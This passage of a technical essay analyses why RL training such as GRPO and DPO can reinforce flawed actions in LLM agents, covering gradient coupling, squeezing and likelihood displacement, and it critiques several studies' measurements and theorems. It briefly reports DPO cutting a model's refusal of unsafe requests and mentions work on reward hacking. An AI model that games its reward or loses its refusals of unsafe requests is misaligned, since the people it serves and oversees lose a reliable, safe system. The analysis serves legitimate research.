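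The repeats may have been harmful despite those two figures. Episodes averaged 16.0 steps and successful ones averaged 12.4, so failed ones must have averaged about 40. Failed episodes therefore accounted for a third of all steps and may have contained most of the repeats. Even if every step in a failed episode was a repeat, about 9% of the steps in successful episodes must have been repeats too. Some of these were probably useful, such as returning to a countertop. The wasted ones did so little harm that outcome rewards would hardly discourage them.

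Small groups are another weakness, since the lemma describes an average over many attempts and GRPO sees perhaps eight. Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, give the probability that a group mixes successes and failures, as it must to contribute anything, for a task with success rate $p$ as

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts per group, about 80% of groups are mixed when the success rate is 82%, but only 15% are when it is 98%. An agent that has nearly mastered a task therefore gets few chances to unlearn its remaining flaws.

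Even a mixed group can reward the flawed action on balance. With the same figures as before, about 56% of groups of eight penalise it, 14% reward it, and the rest do neither. The action is still penalised on average, so small groups make the correction slow and noisy but do not reverse it. Dividing by the standard deviation does not reverse it either. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a single prompt with mixed groups, the expected GRPO update points in the same direction as the ideal gradient and differs only in length.

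The lemma also assumes that attempts with and without the flawed action are otherwise alike. This assumption often fails, because an agent has to do several things right before it can make a late mistake. Suppose half of all attempts find the apple and bring it to the fridge, and the other half fail. At the fridge, the agent is equally likely to cool the apple at once, which succeeds 90% of the time, or to examine the fridge first, which succeeds 70% of the time. The average success rate over all attempts is 40%, so examining the fridge gets an average advantage of +0.3, even though it lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points compared with cooling the apple at once.

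At the fridge, the agent still learns to cool the apple at once. That action has an average advantage of +0.5, and since the two actions compete under the softmax, the one with the larger advantage gains probability. The expected push on the logit of "examine" is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.05 per visit, which equals $-rq(1-q)$. But the agent also learns to find the apple, so it reaches the fridge more often. The total number of redundant examinations can therefore rise during training even as the agent becomes less likely to examine on each visit, which makes a rising total weak evidence that training rewards them.

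### The squeezing effect

When training penalises an unlikely output in a given state, most of the probability it loses goes to outputs that were already likely there, and other unlikely outputs can lose probability too. Ren calls this the squeezing effect and attributes it to improperly applied gradient ascent (here, pushing an output's probability down).

If three actions have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training penalises the third with a step of size 1, the logits change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The probabilities become 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The most likely action gains nearly 0.06, although the penalised action started with only 0.01. Most of that gain comes from the second action, which training did not penalise.

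If the policy's most likely action is flawed, penalties on other bad actions could strengthen it in this way. The danger is greatest when training uses a fixed set of rejected answers, which may be very unlikely under the current policy. GRPO penalises only outputs that the policy has recently produced, so it penalises a bad action with a probability of 0.01 in about one attempt in a hundred.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing still matters under GRPO. They trained mathematics models on up to 10,000 questions and measured how many problems from a 2025 competition the models solved at least once in 128 attempts. This number did not rise steadily with training. They attribute this to squeezing, which would concentrate probability on a few solution paths. The result fits their account, but rewarding already likely outputs could also narrow the model's range, as Tomihari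 found.

Liu and colleagues examine whether squeezing can raise a flawed action's probability despite the penalty, and prove a theorem for three actions. In expectation, each action's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its success rate minus the average success rate. The logit of the flawed action falls because it does worse than average, while that of the good action rises because it does better. The ratio of the good action's probability to the flawed action's therefore grows, however the third action's logit changes.

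The flawed action can still become more likely in absolute terms, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In this example, the agent's favourite action succeeds 20% of the time, and the alternatives are one useless action and one perfect action:

| Action | Success rate | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 20% | 0.600 | −0.012 | 0.604 |
| Useless | 0% | 0.300 | −0.066 | 0.286 |
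| Good | 100% | 0.100 | +0.078 | 0.110 |

The alternatives together succeed 25% of the time, so the flawed action has a small positive $r$ of 0.05. It gains a little because the useless action loses more, but the good action gains faster. As the useless action disappears, the average success rate of the alternatives rises towards 100%, $r$ grows, and the flawed action starts to fall. Squeezing can delay the correction, but on average it cannot make the flawed action gain on the good one. If the flawed action does gain on the good one over many updates, the cause must be outside this state.

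### A constant push from similar samples

Now suppose that rewarded samples in similar states push the flawed action's logit up by a constant amount $c$ per update, measured on the same scale as the penalty. The net push on its logit is

$$c - r\,q\,(1-q)$$

Liu and colleagues call $q$ below 0.5 the safe regime and $q$ above 0.5 the danger zone. In the safe regime, the penalty strengthens as the action becomes more common, which resists the push. In the danger zone, it weakens instead, and they warn that the push can then easily overwhelm the penalty and cause a runaway increase.

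They do not calculate where the runaway begins, but it follows from setting the net push to zero:

$$q = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4c/r}}{2}$$

With $r = 0.4$ and $c = 0.064$, the square root is 0.6 and the balance points are 0.2 and 0.8. The net push on either side of them is as follows:

| $q$ | Penalty $rq(1-q)$ | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | +0.028 |
| 0.2 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | −0.036 |
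| 0.8 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | +0.028 |

If an agent's probability of taking the flawed action starts below 0.8, it settles at 0.2. From 0.1, the probability rises until the penalty balances the push from spillover. From 0.7, it falls because the penalty still exceeds the push, even though the penalty weakens as the probability rises above 0.5. If the probability starts above 0.8, the action takes over. The penalty is strongest at 0.5, so the action can take over from there only if the push exceeds the penalty at every probability.

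Spillover outweighs the penalty at every probability when $c$ is greater than $r/4$, which is 0.1 in this example. With no balance points, the action takes over from any starting probability. Spillover sustains nearly harmless flaws most easily because their threshold is lower. For a wasted step that adds only a 2% risk of failure, the threshold is 0.005.

At the lower balance point, a flawed action can persist at a modest rate indefinitely, even though every update penalizes it. If an agent still takes a flawed step 20% of the time after long training, the penalty and the spillover may be cancelling each other out.

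An action's starting probability also matters because of the upper balance point. In the text on reward miscalibration, Liu and colleagues write that supervised training on examples removes most bad behaviour and that reinforcement learning then weakens it further. This fits the model, in which an action that starts between the two balance points would weaken. However, the remark does not test the model, since an agent with no coupling would also improve.

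To estimate $c$, suppose the same action is correct in one other state, which the agent visits equally often, and 80% of the push on its logit there carries over. If the action raises the success rate by 0.4 in that state and the agent takes it 72% of the time, then $c$ is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.064. The most this state could contribute is 0.08, when the agent takes the action half the time, so one such state cannot reach the limit of 0.1. Two of them could, and so could one state that the agent visits more often.

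### A push that fades as the good action succeeds

A constant push is unrealistic over a whole training run. The reward for a good action has the same form as the penalty for a flawed one, so it too fades as the agent starts taking the action nearly every time. Once the agent always uses the microwave for heating, there are no other heating attempts to compare against, so that choice is no longer rewarded.

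Liu and colleagues therefore follow two samples together. In the first state the action is good and has probability $q_1$. In the second it is flawed and has probability $q_2$. Two constants connect them:

- $\xi$ compares the stakes. If the flawed action adds a failure risk of $r$ in the second state, the good action removes a risk of $\xi r$ in the first.
- $\delta$ is the strength of the coupling, meaning the share of the first sample's expected advantage that reaches the second.

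The flawed action's logit stops rising only if its own penalty is at least as large as the push:

$$q_2(1-q_2) \geq \xi\delta\, q_1(1-q_1)$$

Let $\xi\delta = 0.8$. When $q_1 = 0.5$ and $q_2 = 0.2$, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.20, so the flawed action becomes more likely. When $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_2 = 0.25$, the left side is 0.1875 and the right side is 0.128, so it becomes less likely. The flawed action starts out more likely in the second case, but the good action's probability has less room to rise, so the spillover is smaller.

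Suppose $\xi = 1$, $\delta = 0.8$, and the penalty on the flawed action also holds back the good one. If the good action starts at probability 0.5 and the flawed one at 0.2, the flawed action's probability rises to about 0.23, then falls once the good action's probability reaches just under 0.7. Coupling still slows learning late in the run, when each probability changes at about a fifth of the speed it would without coupling, because the reward in one state and the penalty in the other nearly cancel.

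The outcome is much worse when the flaw is common at the start. If the flawed action starts with a probability of 0.9 and the good action again starts at 0.5, the flawed action climbs past 0.99 and begins to fall only after the good action has also passed 0.99. By then the gradients are tiny, and groups of eight attempts rarely include one without the flaw, so in practice the flaw persists. Without coupling, the penalty would have reduced the flaw from the start.

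Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much the good action must grow before the flawed one begins to fall, but its printed statement needs correcting. The theorem applies when both probabilities are above 0.5 and gives the required growth as a factor of $\exp(\tfrac{1}{2}\xi\delta + \Delta\hat z)$, where $\Delta\hat z$ is the initial gap between the two logits. The proof gives $\exp(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \xi\delta + \Delta\hat z)$, so the printed theorem omits the logarithm. At $\xi\delta = 0.8$, the part of the factor that depends on coupling should be 0.89, but the printed formula gives 1.49. The theorem also applies the factor to "the logit", while the proof applies it to the exponential of the logit.

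Even the corrected version gives only a lower bound on how much the good action must grow, because the proof replaces the exact ratio of the two penalties with a larger, simpler one. The flawed action may keep rising after the good action reaches that bound. The proof also assumes that the flawed action is no more likely than the good one. When both probabilities are above 0.5, this means the flawed action has at least as large a value of $q(1-q)$, so it never rises for any $\xi\delta$ up to 1. The theorem is therefore informative only when $\xi\delta$ exceeds 1, either because the good action has higher stakes or because the effects of many rewarded samples add up.

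### Other penalties, unequal weights and unseen tasks

The model with a constant push includes only spillover from rewarded samples, but penalties spill over too. If the agent also takes the flawed action in another cooling task and fails, that penalty lowers the action's probability here too. If the earlier example included one such state, equally common, with the same $q$ and $r$ and a coupling of 0.8, the total penalty would grow by a factor of 1.8. The balance points would move from 0.2 and 0.8 to about 0.1 and 0.9, and the push needed for takeover from any starting point would rise from 0.1 to 0.18. ALFWorld's training set has slightly more cooling tasks than heating tasks, so an agent that trains on both should get plenty of penalties for wrongly choosing the microwave.

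Dividing by the standard deviation can shift the balance the other way. It doesn't change the direction of the update for a single prompt, but it gives different prompts different weights. With groups of eight, GRPO multiplies the plain gradient by an average of about 2.6 on a task with a 98% success rate and about 1.9 on one with a 50% success rate, counting groups that contribute nothing. If the push comes from the easier task and the penalty from the harder one, the push grows by almost 40% relative to the penalty. A push of 0.064 then acts like one of 0.089, and the balance points move to about 0.33 and 0.67. This brings the upper one much closer to the boundary Liu and colleagues chose.

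When a type of task is missing from training, as the L2 tasks are, the model has no term for the agent's own penalty, so no balance point limits the push. For example, if an agent trains on heating but never on cooling, only penalties that spill over from other tasks can oppose the push towards the microwave.

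## Measurements of coupling in agent and mathematics tasks

Whether a flawed action fades or persists depends on how much of an update in one state carries over to another. The worked examples so far assumed that this share is 80%. The simplest way to measure it in a real model is to take one training step on one sample and see how the probabilities of other samples change.

### Single training steps

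Liu and colleagues measured gradient coupling in ALFWorld using samples collected from an agent, each consisting of a prompt and its output. They took one gradient step on one sample and checked how much the probability of another sample's output changed, repeating this for different combinations of actions. The probabilities shifted noticeably, and they shifted most when the two samples contained the same action under different prompts.

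The output layer alone would produce this pattern, but a real training step changes every layer. The measured shift therefore also includes the part of the kernel that explanations based on hidden states omit, which makes the probe the most direct evidence that coupling occurs in these agents.

The measurement is weaker evidence of harm, because it does not separate pairs by whether the shared action is right in both states. For example, spillover from one heating task to another is useful, but spillover from heating to cooling is harmful. Harmful coupling could be much weaker than helpful coupling if the prompts differ more in harmful pairs. A step on one sample also leaves out the penalties in a real batch, which may offset the shift.

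Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a similar experiment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to a prompt, one preferred and one rejected. After one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The probabilities of most other responses hardly changed, but one response that was close in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the training data.

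The kernel explains why some responses move and others do not. If training starts from the reference model, the first DPO step changes the log-probability of a third response $y'$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) \approx \frac{\eta\beta}{2}\,\big[K(y', y_w) - K(y', y_l)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\beta$ is a constant of the method. Anything that $y'$ has in common with both responses, such as ordinary grammar, cancels out. The third response must therefore have resembled the preferred one more than the rejected one, at least in its gradient.

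Kim and colleagues also prove a theorem that implies that response's probability should not have changed. The theorem calculates each response's change only from the comparisons that include it, which is correct only if different responses are not coupled. They attribute the discrepancy to the way the model represents language. When they took a training step on a whole set of pairs, many preferred responses became less likely.

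### Gradients of successes and failures

The cosine between two gradients is their kernel divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between the average gradient of successful samples and the average gradient of failed samples in Qwen2.5-7B, using both seen and unseen types of task. The cosines ranged from 0.87 to 0.91 in ALFWorld and from 0.74 to 0.85 in ScienceWorld, but only from 0.17 to 0.27 in MATH, a set of competition problems. At face value, the ALFWorld result means that an update that makes the agent's successes on familiar household tasks more likely would increase the likelihood of its failures on unfamiliar ones by nearly as much.

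The similarity did not fall during GRPO, so ordinary training did not teach the model to separate good actions from similar bad ones. The spillover may still have shrunk, because it depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions, and the gradients get shorter as the model becomes more certain of its actions.

The more serious difficulty is that averaging inflates cosines. Suppose that every gradient has length 1 and that any two have a cosine of $\rho$. Two averages of $n$ gradients each then have an inner product of $\rho$ as well. But each average is much shorter than 1, because the parts in which the samples differ largely cancel, and its squared length is only $(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$. Dividing by this gives the cosine between the averages:

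$$c = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and $n = 64$, this is 0.88, so samples with almost nothing in common could produce the ALFWorld result. Liu and colleagues do not state how many samples they averaged, so the table gives the $\rho$ implied by their cosines for three possible values of $n$.

| Tasks | Cosine between averages | Between single samples if $n = 8$ | If $n = 64$ | If $n = 512$ |
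|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.87–0.91 | 0.46–0.56 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.013–0.019 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.74–0.85 | 0.26–0.41 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.006–0.011 |
| MATH | 0.17–0.27 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.003–0.006 | 0.0004–0.0007 |

The absolute similarity in ALFWorld could thus be anything from considerable to negligible. The contrast with mathematics is better supported. If all the averages contain 64 samples, single ALFWorld samples are 16 to 43 times as similar as single MATH samples, while the averages differ only by a factor of three to five.

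However, the averages may not contain equal numbers of samples. An attempt at a MATH problem is one sample, but an ALFWorld attempt can supply up to 30. The formula can also be written as

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = n \cdot \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The left side is between 6.7 and 10.1 for ALFWorld and between 0.20 and 0.37 for MATH. If single samples were equally similar in both, the ALFWorld averages would have to include 18 to 49 times as many samples to explain the difference. Averaging over the same number of attempts in both could produce a ratio close to that. Liu and colleagues also report that ALFWorld samples resemble each other much more than samples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. This is better evidence that agent tasks are unusual, because it compares samples rather than averages.

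A high cosine between average gradients is informative even when the individual gradients have little in common. Suppose the gradients of two successes, or of two failures, have a cosine of $\rho_w$, while those of a success and a failure have a cosine of $\rho_b$. As more samples are averaged, the cosine between the average success gradient and the average failure gradient approaches $\rho_b/\rho_w$. A value of 0.9 would then mean that the cosine between a success and a failure is 90% of the cosine between two successes, even if both are small. The direction of the gradient would therefore depend little on whether the agent succeeded.

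### Why the sign is surprising

The model's log-probability gradients average to zero over its own outputs, as the proof of the covariance formula used. This limits how far successes and failures can resemble each other. Let $p$ be the share of samples that come from successful attempts, $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ the average gradients of successes and failures on some set of tasks, and $v$ any other gradient. With enough samples,

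$$p\,\langle v, \bar g_+\rangle + (1-p)\,\langle v, \bar g_-\rangle \approx 0$$

If $v$ has a positive inner product with the successes, it must have a negative one with the failures. On the same set of tasks, the averages for successes and failures should even point in opposite directions.

Liu and colleagues compare failures with other failures as well as with successes. By this rule, the two comparisons cannot both give cosines near 0.9 if the samples are a fair draw from the model whose gradients they take. A draw can be unfair for several ordinary reasons. Agents often sample at a reduced temperature, which selects likely tokens more often than the model's probabilities imply. If an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes the sampling rates to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The average prediction error is then (+0.18, −0.10, −0.08) instead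 of zero, so successes and failures both push towards the most likely action. Discarding outputs that the simulator cannot parse has a similar effect, because all the remaining samples push towards correct formatting. Sampling from an earlier version of the model also has a similar effect.

The interpretation of the cosine also depends on whether the gradients include the advantage. Multiplying by the advantage reverses the gradients of failures. A high cosine between successes and failures would then be desirable, because rewarding the successes and penalising the failures would change the parameters in similar directions.

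### Shared templates and formatting

The agent prompts that Liu and colleagues use share most of their text, and all require the agent to reason inside one pair of tags and act inside another. Because every output contains these tags, they could explain the high cosines, but the evidence counts against this. A token contributes to the kernel only if the model was unsure of it. Li, Im and Li found that the share of correctly formatted attempts rises sharply in the opening steps of agent training and quickly levels off, and supervised practice beforehand can make this phase very short. If the tags explained most of the similarity, the cosines should have fallen once the model was certain of the tags, but they did not. Stock phrases in the reasoning could still contribute, because the agent still has a choice of words there.

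The fixed text in the prompt makes the hidden states more alike at every position in the output. This is real coupling, because an update then spreads more widely. But similarity that all samples share equally has little effect under GRPO. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every gradient contains the same component, the rewards and penalties on that component cancel, as they do between the two responses in DPO. A flawed action becomes more likely only if its kernel is larger with rewarded samples than with penalised ones.

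The cancellation is exact only if successful and failed attempts carry equal weight, but failed agent attempts tend to run longer. In a group with two successes of 12 steps each and six failures of 30 steps each, counting every step equally gives the successes a total weight of 24 × 1.73 and the failures 180 × −0.58, which sum to about −62. The shared component is then pushed down overall, so common text can affect agents in a way that it does not affect single-answer mathematics.

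Two changes to the measurement would resolve much of this ambiguity. The first is to subtract each group's average gradient before computing cosine similarities, which removes what all the samples share. The second is to compute gradients from the action tokens alone, without tags or reasoning. If the gradients of successes and failures were still similar, the similarity would be of the kind that can strengthen particular flawed actions.

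### Hidden states of correct and wrong trajectories

Li, Im and Li looked at hidden states instead of gradients. They used Qwen2.5-7B's trajectories from ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop), and a task in which the agent answers questions with a search engine. For each trajectory, they averaged the last layer's hidden states over the response tokens and plotted the result. Correct and wrong trajectories overlapped substantially in all three tasks.

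The same model's responses to UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, were much more spread out. This is unsurprising, because UltraFeedback's prompts vary while the agent tasks reuse a template. The contrast does not show how agent tasks compare with mathematics, where the questions also vary but the answers have a fairly uniform form.

Whether two groups overlap in a plot is weak evidence about the kernel. The plot compresses thousands of dimensions, so groups that overlap in it may be easy to separate in the full space. Even groups that are easy to separate can be strongly coupled. In the appliance example, the heating and cooling states had an inner product of 0.9. They can still be told apart easily, but in the output layer 90% of an update made in one state carries over to the other. Coupling depends on the inner product of the hidden states, which was usually positive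 in Tomihari's measurements, even for unrelated instructions.

In another experiment, with Llama 3.2-3B on WebShop, Li, Im and Li measured something closer to the kernel. They computed each trajectory's average gradient inner product with the other trajectories in its group and compared it with the trajectory's advantage. Shortly before one of the surges of randomness that they study, trajectories with negative advantages had systematically larger inner products than those with positive advantages. Shortly after the surge, the relationship was much flatter and partly reversed.

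The averaging objection does not apply in the same way to this experiment, because it uses individual trajectories. The experiment also shows that coupling varies with the advantage and changes within one training run, which a single cosine cannot show. But an inner product grows with the norms of the gradients, and a trajectory with more tokens usually has a larger gradient norm. If the failures were longer or contained more unlikely tokens, their inner products would be larger without their gradients being more closely aligned. All the trajectories in a group also attempt the same task, so the result does not show how much one task affects another.

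### Reasoning and tool use

In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B as it answered factual questions with a search engine. For each of 16 attempts, they computed one gradient from the reasoning tokens and another from the tokens in search queries. These two gradients were nearly at right angles within the same attempt, while gradients of the same kind from different attempts had only small angles between them.

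This fits the earlier fridge example, where pairing a verb from one command with an object from the other added nothing to the kernel. Reasoning and queries may differ in a similar way. The finding suggests that coupling depends on the role of the text as well as on a shared topic. It does not contradict Liu and colleagues, whose argument concerns the same sort of output in different states.

Each of these gradients combines many tokens, so averaging may have inflated the similarity between attempts. But averaging cannot explain why the combined gradients of reasoning and queries are nearly orthogonal. For that to happen, the inner products between the gradients of individual reasoning and query tokens must be close to zero on average.

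Li, Yi and colleagues interpret the right angles as a conflict, in which a joint update follows a compromise direction that suits neither skill. To first order this is wrong. If $g_r$ and $g_a$ are at right angles, then

$$\langle g_r,\; g_r + g_a \rangle = \lVert g_r \rVert^2$$

so the joint step improves the reasoning exactly as much as a step on the reasoning alone, and the same is true of the queries. A cost arises only if something limits the length of the total step. With two gradients of equal length and a fixed step size, each skill would make about 71% of the progress it would make alone.

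The experiments nonetheless found that the model scored lower when the two skills were trained together. The researchers froze the model and gave it two low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights. One adapter learned only from reasoning tokens and the other only from query tokens. Across seven sets of questions, the 3B base model averaged 40.5% with the separate adapters, compared with 30.3% when both skills shared all its parameters. A single adapter with the same total rank did about as well as the fully shared model, so the gain did not come from the adapters' size or from freezing the original weights.

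Separate adapters helped a stronger model much less. On the four question sets that also have results for Qwen3-14B-Base, they raised the average score by 9.0 points for the 3B base model, 8.4 for the 7B and 1.7 for the 14B. The 14B model also belongs to a newer family, so its size may not be the reason for the smaller gain. These are scores after training, and the gradient angles were measured on the 3B model.

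Cosines measured at a single point in training therefore do not reliably predict what happens over a full run. Here performance fell substantially even though the cosine was near zero, perhaps because of limits on the step size or effects that build up over many updates. Performance could equally fall little or not at all when the cosine is near one.

*TraPO* assumes that gradients from correct answers are at right angles to gradients from incorrect answers, and that gradients within each group are aligned. It justifies this by arguing that extremely wide networks have room to represent conflicting patterns in separate directions.

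The low cosines in MATH fit this assumption better than the high ones in ALFWorld. But the assumption cannot be exactly right for any model, because the gradients under each question average to zero. If the correct answers to one question have a positive kernel with a correct answer to another, the incorrect answers to the first question must have a negative kernel with it on average. This does not harm *TraPO*, because penalising the incorrect answers would then further raise the probability of the correct one. The assumption that correct answers always align is the weak point, because two states that call for opposite actions can look as similar as two questions solved by the same method.

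### From similarity to failures on new tasks

These measurements all concern the existence or strength of coupling, but Liu and colleagues also offer evidence about its consequences. At several points during GRPO training, they collected cases where an agent had repeated an action and had it choose again ten times in each case. The share of cases in which the agent repeated itself five of the ten times grew during training, although repetition was more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

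Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged five times whether each action was good or bad. Some bad actions became rarer from the start. The agent chose others more consistently at first, and these declined only once it chose the good actions very consistently. A few remained common. The paper's model of two coupled samples predicts this course.

Other explanations predict similar results. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so any action the agent already favours, good or bad, may become more consistent. A repeated step that rarely causes failure also receives almost no penalty, so training does little to reduce it. The delay before some bad actions decline is more specific to coupling, but it could also occur if those actions are harder to recognise as bad and the agent learns about them late.

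An experiment that changes only the coupling would be more informative. It could be modeled on the separate adapters of Li, Yi and colleagues or the separate-parameter control in Li, Pandey and Chen's work on reward hacking. One could train an ALFWorld agent with one adapter for heating tasks and another for cooling tasks, and compare it with an agent that has a single adapter of the same total rank. If the agent with separate adapters chose the wrong appliance less often, coupling between the two types of task would be the likely cause of the other agent's additional errors.

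That design cannot explain failures on unseen types of task, because no adapter would have learned anything about them. It also removes the coupling that helps the agent along with the coupling that harms it. A more precise method is to remove only the part of each update that affects a particular flawed action. If $g$ is the update and $f$ is the gradient of the flawed action in the unseen task, one would use

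$$\tilde g = g - \frac{\langle g, f \rangle}{\langle f, f \rangle}\, f$$

This update has an inner product of zero with $f$, so to first order it leaves the probability of the flawed action unchanged. An agent could learn to heat things with updates that have no direct effect on whether it chooses the microwave in cooling tasks. A second agent would train with updates that are shortened by the same amount but keep their original direction. If only the first agent stopped using the microwave in cooling tasks, the spillover must have caused the error. The method uses the test tasks during training, so it would be a way to diagnose the error, not to fix it.

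Removing the part of one sample's gradient that it shares with another's would weaken the update by an amount that depends on the cosine between the two. In the appliance example, the two gradients for "microwave" have a cosine of 0.9 in the output layer. Removing the shared part would leave only 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the update's effect on the heating task, so the agent would need steps about five times as large to learn at the same speed. At a cosine of 0.1, the update would lose 1% of its effect.

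## Penalties on bad samples that lower the probability of good ones

The kernel is symmetric, so when it is positive between a good sample and a bad one, rewarding the good sample can make the bad one more likely, and penalising the bad sample can make the good one less likely. For example, if rewarding "microwave" in a heating task makes it more likely in a cooling task, then penalising it in the cooling task makes it less likely in the heating task.

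Suppose one update contains both samples. The good one has gradient $g$ and advantage $A_+$, the bad one has gradient $b$ and advantage $-A_-$, and the cosine between the gradients is a positive number $\rho$. To first order,

$$\Delta \log \pi(\text{good}) \approx \eta\,\lVert g\rVert\,\big(A_+\lVert g\rVert - \rho\,A_-\lVert b\rVert\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(\text{bad}) \approx \eta\,\lVert b\rVert\,\big(\rho\,A_+\lVert g\rVert - A_-\lVert b\rVert\big)$$

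The outcome depends on the strength of the penalty relative to the reward, given by the ratio of $A_-\lVert b\rVert$ to $A_+\lVert g\rVert$. The bad sample's probability rises if this ratio is below the cosine $\rho$, and the good sample's probability falls if it is above $1/\rho$. When $\rho$ is 0.5, any ratio between 0.5 and 2 makes the good sample more likely and the bad one less likely, but when $\rho$ is 0.9, the ratio has to lie between 0.9 and 1.11.

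In the appliance example, the gradients for "microwave" in the two states have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.9. If "microwave" gets an advantage of 1 in the heating state and −1.2 in the cooling state, the combined push on "microwave" in the heating state is 0.54 − 1.2 × 0.486 = −0.043. The agent becomes less likely to heat the apple correctly, although training rewarded it for doing so. Three cooling samples with an advantage of −0.4 each would have the same effect, so the number of penalized samples matters as much as the size of each penalty.

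Within a group of attempts at one task, GRPO fixes part of this balance. The successes' advantages add up to the same size as the failures', as *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) proves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) writes the whole update for one prompt as

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of its successes and failures. The successes lose log-probability on average only if $\langle \bar s_+, \bar s_-\rangle$ exceeds $\lVert \bar s_+\rVert^2$, which requires the average failure gradient to be the longer of the two. A lone failure among seven successes can easily meet that condition, because averaging seven gradients cancels much of their length and a single gradient keeps all of its own. Nothing enforces a similar balance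 between different tasks.

### Likelihood displacement in preference training

Researchers first studied the falling probability of good samples in DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, so both can fall while the loss improves. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

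This fall must come through the hidden state, because the output layer can only raise the preferred word's log-probability or leave it unchanged. For one-word answers, the output layer's contribution is proportional to $1 - p_+ + p_-$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected words, and this is never negative. Training moves the hidden state along the row of $W$ for "No" minus the row for "Never". The subtraction cancels what the two rows share, including much of what made "No" likely, and the remaining direction can favour a word with the opposite meaning. So even under one prompt, the part of the kernel outside the output layer can outweigh the output layer's effect.

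With longer answers, the similarity of the hidden states matters too. Razin and colleagues score each pair by

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\ \sum_{k'} h_{k'}^- \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\rVert^2$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden states along the preferred and rejected responses. A high score marks a pair that is likely to lower the preferred response. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard set of such requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop. Other studies also blame similar pairs, although they measure similarity in different ways, according to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026).

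### One GRPO update at a time

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng and colleagues tested whether GRPO avoids this problem, since it penalises only responses the model has just produced. They sampled eight responses to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect responses. For each of these, they made one GRPO update on that question alone, measured the change in log-probability of its correct responses, and reset the model before the next question. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with every negative advantage set to zero, so that only correct responses contributed to the update.

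The positive-only update raised the likelihood of correct responses much more than ordinary GRPO did, several times more for many questions. Under ordinary GRPO, the likelihood of many correct responses rose only slightly, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct responses to a significant share of the questions became less likely. Deng and colleagues call both the small gains and the losses lazy likelihood displacement (LLD). For some questions, however, the likelihood of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's correct responses rose more with the penalties than without them.

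To first order, the positive-only update differs from the full one by $\sigma\,\langle \bar s_+, \bar s_-\rangle$ in its effect on the correct responses. Comparing the two updates therefore gives the sign of the coupling between successes and failures for each question, and that sign is mostly positive. This is odd, because with enough fair samples the two average gradients should point in opposite directions, and penalising the failures should help.

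Chance can have a large effect in groups of eight, and the training step itself may also contribute to the result. If the optimiser or a cap on gradient length makes every update the same size, the positive-only update has an advantage whatever the kernel, because its whole step goes towards the correct responses. Ren, who took part in the study, also describes enlarging the learning rate to make the trends visible. A large step in any direction lowers the average log-probability of outputs sampled before it, which may account for some of the measured laziness. For example, if an agent chooses evenly between two actions and an update moves their probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, their log-probabilities change by +0.59 and −1.61, an average drop of 0.51.

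### Finding the affected questions

Deng and colleagues adapted Razin and colleagues' idea to groups of responses. For a correct response $y$, their hidden-embedding score is

$$a_- \sum_{\text{incorrect } y_j} K_W(y, y_j) \;-\; a_+ \sum_{\text{correct } y_i} K_W(y, y_i)$$

Here $K_W$ is the output-layer part of the kernel, and $a_+$ and $a_-$ are the sizes of the advantages. The score is the output layer's predicted change in log-probability with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts a small gain or a loss.

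They ranked questions by this score and by the measured change, then counted how many questions appeared near the top of both lists:

| Model | Questions | Overlap in top 10 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 57 | 50% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47 | 60% | 21.3% |

A random ranking would match five of the top ten in the first case about 1% of the time, and six in the second about 0.3% of the time. The score therefore identifies the most affected questions better than chance without using the rest of the network, but it misses four or five of the top ten.

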